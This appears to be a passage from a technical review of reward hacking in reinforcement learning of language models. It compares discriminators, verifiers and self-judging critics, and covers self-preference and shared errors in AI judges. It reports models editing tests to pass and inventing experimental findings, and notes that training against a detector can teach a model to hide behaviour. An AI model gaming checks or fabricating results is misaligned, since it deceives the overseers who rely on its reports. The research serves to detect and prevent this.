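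In all these experiments, the "truth" was a model's judgement. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) instead uses a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. A model has to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that decided the outcome. The true reward penalises both missing and superfluous features, and training on it for 150 steps raised its average from 0.731 to 0.871. Training on one faulty scorer, which ignored superfluous features, brought that scorer's reward to 0.940, but the true reward fell to 0.667. In one explanation, the model named eight features when only three mattered.

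Other faulty scorers had different effects. Random noise weakened learning, while an AI judge that mostly kept the right ranking did no harm. The most damaging scorers overrated something the generator could easily do more of. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure, but not the amount of damage, from a test of the scorer and a short pilot run.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

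Retraining the discriminator on the generator's new outputs should correct many of these errors. Three teams have compared this with leaving the discriminator frozen.

In one test of RAL, Bou and colleagues asked a generator for a credible research abstract without naming a field. The reference abstracts were all biomedical. In one version, the judge was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told that the real abstracts were medical or biomedical. It compared a real abstract with a generated one, and the generator earned a reward of 1 whenever Haiku judged the generated one to be real. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge was trained alongside the generator, almost all the abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity dipped at first, then returned to roughly its starting level.

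A frozen judge that considers one generated abstract at a time can't penalise repetition, because the hundredth abstract about oysters is as convincing as the first. A co-trained judge can learn that oysters are a sign of the generator. If the topic appears in 98% of generated abstracts and in one real abstract in 10,000, the optimal discriminator gives an abstract about oysters a score of about 0.0001. The two judges also differed in training data and reward. Haiku, the frozen judge, was not trained on the reference abstracts and gave only a yes-or-no reward, whereas the co-trained judge learned from 5,000 of them and returned a probability.

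Wiliński and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with PARED, where answer length is one of the discriminator's eight features. They initially fitted the discriminator the same way in both versions, but kept refitting it in only one. The initial discriminator had learned that longer answers were more likely to be the expert's. When it was frozen, a fine-tuned generator's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then, the discriminator rated a randomly chosen expert answer as more expert-like than a generated one only 7.6% of the time. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the expert answer was rated higher about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the generator matched the expert perfectly.

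The table gives win rates against the original chat model, excluding ties.

| Features and starting model | Frozen discriminator | Co-trained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| With length, after fine-tuning | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| With length, from the original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length, after fine-tuning | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Without length, from the original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Without the length feature, freezing the discriminator made almost no difference. A frozen discriminator may therefore be adequate if the generator can't push any rewarded feature to an extreme. When the features are named, a developer can read their weights and remove the feature that causes trouble. Retraining is more useful for a discriminator that takes raw text as input, because it has no such list of features.

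Ye and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with a co-trained one in adversarial distillation on raw text. They first fine-tuned a student model on the teacher's answers. For the frozen version, they trained a discriminator on the student's outputs for two passes through the data and then fixed its weights. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning against it, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. This did not happen at any point in the run with the co-trained discriminator. Thorough initial training of the frozen discriminator did not prevent the failure because the student was not yet writing such long answers.

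### Cycling, forgetting and loss of signal

Co-training has its own problems, because each model is learning from another that keeps changing, and one of these problems is cycling. In the RAL experiment on grant abstracts, the judge's accuracy on new outputs repeatedly fell and recovered. The generator produced something the judge misclassified, the judge learned to recognise it, and the generator then switched to something else.

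Such cycles can be progress if each one removes another difference between the generator's outputs and the reference texts. They can also repeat without progress, if the judge stops detecting an old trick and the generator returns to it. One way to distinguish the two is to test the judge on old outputs. In the grant experiment, its accuracy on those stayed high, so it could still detect the old tricks.

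The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old outputs into the discriminator's training data. Damani and colleagues draw half of the generator's examples from its most recent outputs and half from a random sample of everything it has produced, using only outputs that pass the verifier. This resembles Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which compares the expert with every earlier policy.

Replay can also push a good generator in the wrong direction. Suppose a generator now matches the expert exactly, giving output *a* 70% of the time and output *b* 30% of the time, but half of the replayed data comes from a period when it always gave *a*. The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of 85% *a* and 15% *b*. Its optimal scores are 0.45 for *a* and 0.67 for *b*, so training against it pushes the generator to give *b* too often. The effect fades as newer outputs replace the old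 ones.

A second remedy smooths changes in the reward. In the grant experiment, Bou and colleagues kept two copies of the judge. One trained normally, and the other calculated the rewards. After each update, the weights of the reward copy moved a small step towards those of the training copy:

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\phi + \tau\,\phi.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, the reward copy would reflect about 65% of a sudden change in the training copy after ten updates. This gives the generator a steadier target, but also more time to exploit a mistake that the training copy has already corrected.

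The generator can also lose its training signal. Both teams use a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average, so the generator learns nothing from a prompt if all the answers get the same score. This can happen when the discriminator can't distinguish the two sources at all, or when it is so confident that it gives every generated answer a score near zero. A fixed scorer can have the same problem. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' scorers checked only whether the model stated the right decision. The model soon did so every time, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

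To keep a discriminator from getting too far ahead of the model, developers can skip some of its updates. Damani and colleagues update theirs only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80%. Bou and colleagues use a moving average of accuracy, with a threshold between 75% and 90% depending on the task. They also limit the number of consecutive skips so that the discriminator doesn't stay frozen.

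The balance between the model and the discriminator at the start of training also affects the result. Ye and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 on the main test set when both models had a warm-up stage. It scored 49.7 without its own warm-up, which they attribute to the discriminator telling student from teacher too easily. When only the discriminator's warm-up was removed, the student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary fine-tuning.

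These measures reduce instability but don't remove it. Bou and colleagues' generator still had large drops in performance during the grant experiment, but recovered. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability in their runs, perhaps because their discriminator has so few weights.

### Correctness multiplied by resemblance

Co-training gives an origin discriminator no direct information about correctness. Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), therefore gives an answer $y$ the reward

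$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes the verifier}]\times D(y).$$

The discriminator trains only on fixes that pass, so it has to look for differences other than obvious errors.

The average reward is the share of answers that pass, multiplied by the average score of those that do. Against an optimal discriminator, the second factor is

$$\frac12 - \frac14\sum_y \frac{\big(p_{\text{expert}}(y)-p_{\text{model}}(y)\big)^2}{p_{\text{expert}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)},$$

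where $p_{\text{model}}$ covers only the passing answers. The sum is known as the Vincze-Le Cam divergence. If programs a, b and c all passed the tests, the original model would earn 0.44 on average and a perfect imitator 0.5. Using $D$ itself also keeps every reward between 0 and 1. The log density ratio can be negative, so under that formula a correct but unusual fix could earn less than a wrong one.

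On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone. The model trained only on tests learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as people's. Training on the discriminator's score alone produced small edits but no gain in accuracy. One faulty program used Python's exclusive-or operator where it needed exponentiation, and stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and changed nothing else, while the fine-tuned model corrected only the first.

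For stories, the "verifier" was an AI judge that compared each generated story with a human one, so VARL combined a frozen quality discriminator with a co-trained origin discriminator. The win rate against human stories, as measured by a different AI judge, rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the first judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but the stories were less varied. More than half of these stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, a fault that was almost absent with the other methods. The origin discriminator limited how far the generator could exploit the first judge's biases.

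The third test used a deliberately flawed verifier. The task was to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with the solution and one with the test that checks it. A model could pass by rewriting the test. Another AI had written the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheated in this way. A model trained on the verifier alone stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a verifier that the model couldn't cheat. The VARL model cheated about 1% of the time.

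Cheating did increase briefly around step 30 of VARL's training. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the generator had written the answer. If the generator cheated half the time, an optimal discriminator would give a cheating answer 0.17 and an honest one 0.64. But this penalty should disappear when the generator cheats as often as the demonstrations do, 10% of the time. The actual rate was lower, so matching the demonstrations can't be the whole explanation.

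A KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model failed to prevent cheating on this task, and the cheating rate was above 96% at every penalty strength tested. The penalty was probably too small. If the fine-tuned model cheated 10% of the time, the strongest penalty would reduce the reward for always cheating by only $0.01\times\ln 10\approx0.023$, whereas a passing answer receives a reward of 1.

Multiplying the two rewards matters here as well. If they were added, a cheating answer would still earn 1 from the verifier even with a discriminator score of zero. Whether the rewards were added or multiplied made little difference on bug fixing, but multiplying worked much better with the flawed verifier.

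### Penalising departure from a trusted policy

VARL needs demonstrations of good work. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a discriminator in a related way when developers have only a policy they trust to behave acceptably, such as a model of ordinary drivers. The discriminator distinguishes the situations and actions of the policy in training from those of the trusted policy. Its output is used to reduce the reward when the new policy moves away from the trusted one, but the new policy can still improve on it.

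They define a proxy reward as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the trusted policy's behaviour, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the trusted policy does. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But a policy that optimises average speed learns to block the motorway's entrance ramps, so the cars already on the motorway go faster and the others wait indefinitely.

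Let $r$ be the correlation, and measure gains over the trusted policy in standard deviations of each reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1. With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2=1$, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy had to move as far as $\chi^2=4$ for the same proxy gain, the bound would be −0.25, which no longer rules out harm.

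The $\chi^2$ divergence penalises rare behaviour much more than KL does. In the earlier example of a policy that always takes a one-in-a-million action, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats, but the $\chi^2$ divergence is almost a million. The bound also compares the situations the policies reach, as GAIL does. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the trusted policy action by action, yet the patient's glucose level ended up far outside the healthy range.

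The table gives the true reward in three simulations, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic response | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
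| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The discriminator-based penalty prevented reward hacking in all three and improved on the trusted policy. But Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer normally wouldn't know the true reward. On the pandemic task, the penalty also prevented most of the possible improvement, since good policies there may look quite unlike the trusted one.

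For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations, and developers can calculate the probability ratio without a discriminator. The $\chi^2$ penalty did only slightly better than KL in that experiment (16.94 against 16.81, from a starting score of 16.37). The distinction between actions and situations should matter more for agents that take many steps.

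### Differences that remain after co-training

A co-trained discriminator can remove only the differences it can detect. PARED's score does not discourage the generator from departing from the expert in ways its eight features miss. Similarly, VARL's discriminator receives the finished program but not the reasoning that led to it.

As the grant-abstract generator trained, it increasingly supported its hypotheses with preliminary findings, as real applicants do. It had only a title to work from, so it invented the findings. The judge received only the title and abstract, so it could not check whether any experiment had taken place. Plausible fabricated results therefore raised the score, and further co-training would only make them more plausible. Training against a detector can also teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of stopping it.

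The scores may not reveal such a problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose the share of answers it accepts rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up, but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 42%.

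They prove that no monitor can detect this from the training record alone, because the verifier would return the same labels if all the accepted answers were correct. The same reasoning applies to a discriminator that gives a true finding and an invented one the same score. Detecting the difference requires information from outside the training loop. Moya and colleagues get it by auditing some of the accepted answers to see whether they are correct, and they use the results to adjust training. In their test on a language model, correctness had been falling as the verifier's reward rose, and the audits reversed the decline.

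## One model in both roles, or two

An auditor that makes the same mistakes as the generator is of little use. But the generator itself is the easiest auditor to obtain, and several training methods use one model for both roles.

Using one model in both roles has practical advantages. The developer stores one set of weights instead of two. Whatever the model learns about a task in one role is available in the other, since recognising a false step in a proof and avoiding one require much the same knowledge. The judge also improves along with the generator, so the generator is less likely to become too capable for it to assess. But the model could earn reward by approving its own work, so something outside the model has to determine which verdicts are right.

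### Loops in which one model does both jobs

Cai and colleagues use a single language model as both policy and critic, and each training batch mixes answers with verdicts. On the mathematics problems, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for choosing the policy's answer. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 if the critic declares a tie.

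The critic's reward for a verdict adjusts only that verdict, and it depends on which answer really came from the expert, which the model can't change. A tie therefore gives the critic a higher expected reward only when its chance of identifying the expert's answer is below 55%. If training added the two roles' rewards together, the model would do best by always declaring a tie, since a tie gives a total reward of 1.15 and any other verdict gives 1.

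This does not prevent every failure. When Cai and colleagues stopped mixing old answers into the critic's training data, its reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic labelled every pair a tie, and the policy learned nothing more.

They also tested the effect of sharing weights by training a separate critic for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 41.3% with shared weights and 39.4% with separate ones. The difference is about 12 of the 635 test problems and could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

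A shared critic can also select among the model's own answers. In a knockout tournament between 16 answers to each problem, with four verdicts per match, the critic raised the small model's accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 57.8% to 68.4%. Models only prompted to judge their own answers often gain nothing, so the gains probably came from the critic's training.

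An earlier method, SPIN, merges the two roles completely. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a fine-tuned model and repeat three steps:

1. The current model $p_t$ answers the prompts in the fine-tuning data.
2. A discriminator $f$ learns to score each demonstrated answer $y$ above the model's answer $y'$, by minimising the average of $\log(1+e^{-(f(y)-f(y'))})$.
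3. The next model, $p_{t+1}$, maximises its average score minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{t+1}\,\|\,p_t)$.

The last two steps reduce to one. By the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, the best next model is proportional to $p_t\,e^{f/\lambda}$, so

$$f(y) = \lambda\log\frac{p_{t+1}(y)}{p_t(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

If the discriminator has this form from the start, fitting it produces the next generator directly. An answer's score then measures how much more probable the new model makes it.

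In the three-answer example, a perfect discriminator's score is the log density ratio. With $\lambda=1$, the model would match the expert after one round. With $\lambda=2$, it would give answer a 66% of the time and answer b 34% after one round, and 68% and 32% after two. Once the model matches the expert, further training doesn't change it. Because the model's own answers are always treated as the worse ones in the comparison, it can't gain by approving them, and it can't learn to do better than the demonstrations.

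SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas continuing ordinary fine-tuning on the same data brought no further improvement. But when Cai and colleagues ran a similar loop, repeating DPO for three rounds, their model's accuracy on the puzzle of making 24 fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.5% after the second and 32.2% after the third.

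Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, use experts' marks instead of demonstrations. Their system writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no simple program can check:

1. Mathematicians mark AI-written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier learns to list each proof's flaws and predict its mark.
2. A verifier could predict the right mark but invent the flaws. Mathematicians therefore also mark some of its reports, and a meta-verifier learns to predict those marks. The verifier's reward is now its accuracy on the proof's mark multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its report.
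3. The generator starts as a copy of the verifier. It writes a proof and then its own assessment of that proof, and the verifier marks both.
4. The next round's verifier starts from a model trained to do both jobs.

The second check raised the average rating of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its marks less accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the reward, so part of the rise could be over-optimisation.

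The generator has to assess its own proofs because, without this training, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Leaving out a check of the format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's mark for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own mark and $m$ is the quality of its assessment. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw. If the verifier finds it, $s=0$, and the generator earns up to 0.24 for giving the proof a 0 and nothing for giving it a 1. If the verifier misses it, $s=1$, and the generator earns 0.76 for correctly giving the proof a 0 but up to 1 for calling it perfect. The reward therefore favours accurate self-assessment only for flaws that the verifier can find.

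As the proofs became harder to mark, Shao and colleagues automated the marking. They ran many checks on each proof and used meta-verification to confirm any reported flaw. A proof with no confirmed flaws got a mark of 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely, and quality checks showed that its marks agreed well with experts' marks. If one check finds a flaw 20% of the time, 64 independent checks will all miss it less than one time in a million, but if the model can't recognise the flaw at all, every check will miss it.

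The final model both writes and checks proofs. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One model can therefore learn both jobs well, but this experiment does not compare the model with a generator trained by an unrelated verifier.

### Do models favour their own outputs?

In all three methods, outside labels correct the judge at some stage. A model that is only prompted to judge gets no such correction and may favour its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles from two datasets. Each tended to choose its own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning the other two models to recognise their own work strengthened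 their preference for it, and this preference rose roughly linearly with their accuracy at recognising it. When the researchers swapped the authorship labels on the summaries, both GPT models switched to the ones labelled as theirs on one of the datasets.

However, a judge that votes for its own bad answer may just be unable to tell that the answer is bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. They counted only the extra support a judge gave its own answer as self-preference. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect.

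Self-preference disappeared for the news summaries. On one dataset, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49% chance of being the better one, about 18 percentage points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. But some larger models still favoured their own outputs on other tasks. On a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%, 19 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers.

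Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for unrelated models' failures. On coding problems, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of 12 judges, and about 20 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%. It rarely passed other models' failures, which raises the ratio, and the mistakes left in its own code may be the ones it is least able to detect. On a test of instruction following, only two judges had ratios clearly above 1.

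The bias was worst when a judge compared two answers directly, as Cai and colleagues' critic does. Their training should counteract the bias, because the critic loses reward when it prefers the policy's answer to the expert's. But the training also teaches the model to recognise its own work, which might make it a more biased judge if someone later asks it to assess the quality of answers. None of the three studies of self-preference tests a critic trained this way.

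### Errors in common

Even an unbiased judge is of little help if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose a generator gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a judge is 90% accurate, so it misjudges 100 of the 1,000 answers. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, the judge approves about 10 of the wrong answers, and errors get through on 1% of the questions. If they overlap completely, it approves all 1,000 answers, including the 100 wrong ones, and errors get through on 10%.

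A measure called error consistency covers the cases in between:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the generator and judge are both right or both wrong. The share expected by chance is $c_{\text{exp}}$, which is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ in this example. If both are wrong on a share $o$ of the questions, then $c_{\text{obs}}=0.8+2o$, which gives $o=0.01+0.09k$.

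| Error consistency $k$ | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 6.0% |
| 1 (full overlap) | 100 | 0 | 10% |

A modest overlap of 0.2 nearly triples the number of wrong answers the judge approves. An independent judge that was wrong twice as often would approve only 20 wrong answers, though it would also reject 180 right ones.

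In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured overlap using a refined version of $k$ that also accounts for whether two models give the same wrong answer. Nine judges marked other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

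Using a judge from another company may therefore help less than hoped. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. These results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Training against a judge can also create overlap. Suppose the mistakes are independent at first, and the generator learns to avoid the 90 errors that the judge catches. The generator has improved a great deal, but the judge approves all 10 remaining errors. A judge with separate weights has the same problem, so measuring the remaining errors requires another judge that supplied no rewards.

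### Larger separate judges

A separate judge can be larger than the generator. Bou and colleagues compared judges of different sizes while keeping the generator the same. The table gives parameter counts in billions (B) and, as before, reports an average score instead of an accuracy for the code task.

| Task | Generator | Judge of the same size | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) |
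| Reaching a target number in code (Countdown-Code) | 1.7B | 71.8% | 87.8% (32B) |
| Molecular formulas | 8B | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) |

The first two gains from a larger judge are well outside the margins of error, while the third is less certain. On multiplication and the code task, larger judges' scores also depended more closely on how far an answer was from the correct number, which helps when all the generator's answers are wrong.

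Every judge had its own weights, even those the same size as the generator, so the experiment tests the effect of judge size, not of sharing weights. The judges gave one-token verdicts without reasoning. A smaller judge that reasons first, like Cai and colleagues' critic, might make up part of the difference, but this comparison did not include one. Larger judges increase the compute needed for training. The 32B judge has about 19 times as many parameters as the 1.7B generator, although developers can discard it after training.

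### Choosing a judge

Cai and colleagues ran the only direct test here of whether to share weights, and the small difference they found doesn't settle the question. Sharing should be less risky when the judge's reward depends on outside facts, such as who wrote an answer or what mark an expert gave. If a model's own verdicts become its training labels, as in the last rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2, its blind spots could persist from one round to the next. This is a conjecture, since Shao and colleagues did not compare their automated rounds with rounds that used an unrelated judge.

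The evidence that larger judges give better rewards is stronger, but it comes from one family of models. Bou and colleagues used Qwen3 for all their generators and trained judges, so they did not test whether a judge with different training data would do better. Goel and colleagues offer indirect evidence that it might. When they trained strong models on weaker models' labels, the strong models improved more if the two had made different mistakes. But Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the judges' quality mattered more than the variety of families.

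Developers also have to decide what information to give the judge. Bou and colleagues hide the generator's reasoning because, like network activations, it would reveal the source. They also exclude badly formatted outputs from the judge's training in case they contain some of the reasoning. On the code task, however, they tell the judge whether the generator has edited the test file. They saw little cheating, but unlike Damani and colleagues' generator, theirs had not trained on examples of cheating. If the judge rates quality, Panickssery and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels is a reason to hide the author's name, although the judge might still recognise the author's style.

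Someone also has to check the judge. In the automated marking for DeepSeekMath-V2, meta-verification only checks whether the flaws that the verifier reports are real, so it can't find a flaw that every report misses. Bou and colleagues checked their grant abstracts without relying on the training judge's reports. They used five AI judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to compare real and generated abstracts, and none of the five supplied rewards. Such a check stays independent only if developers don't use its verdicts in training or to decide which version of the generator to keep.
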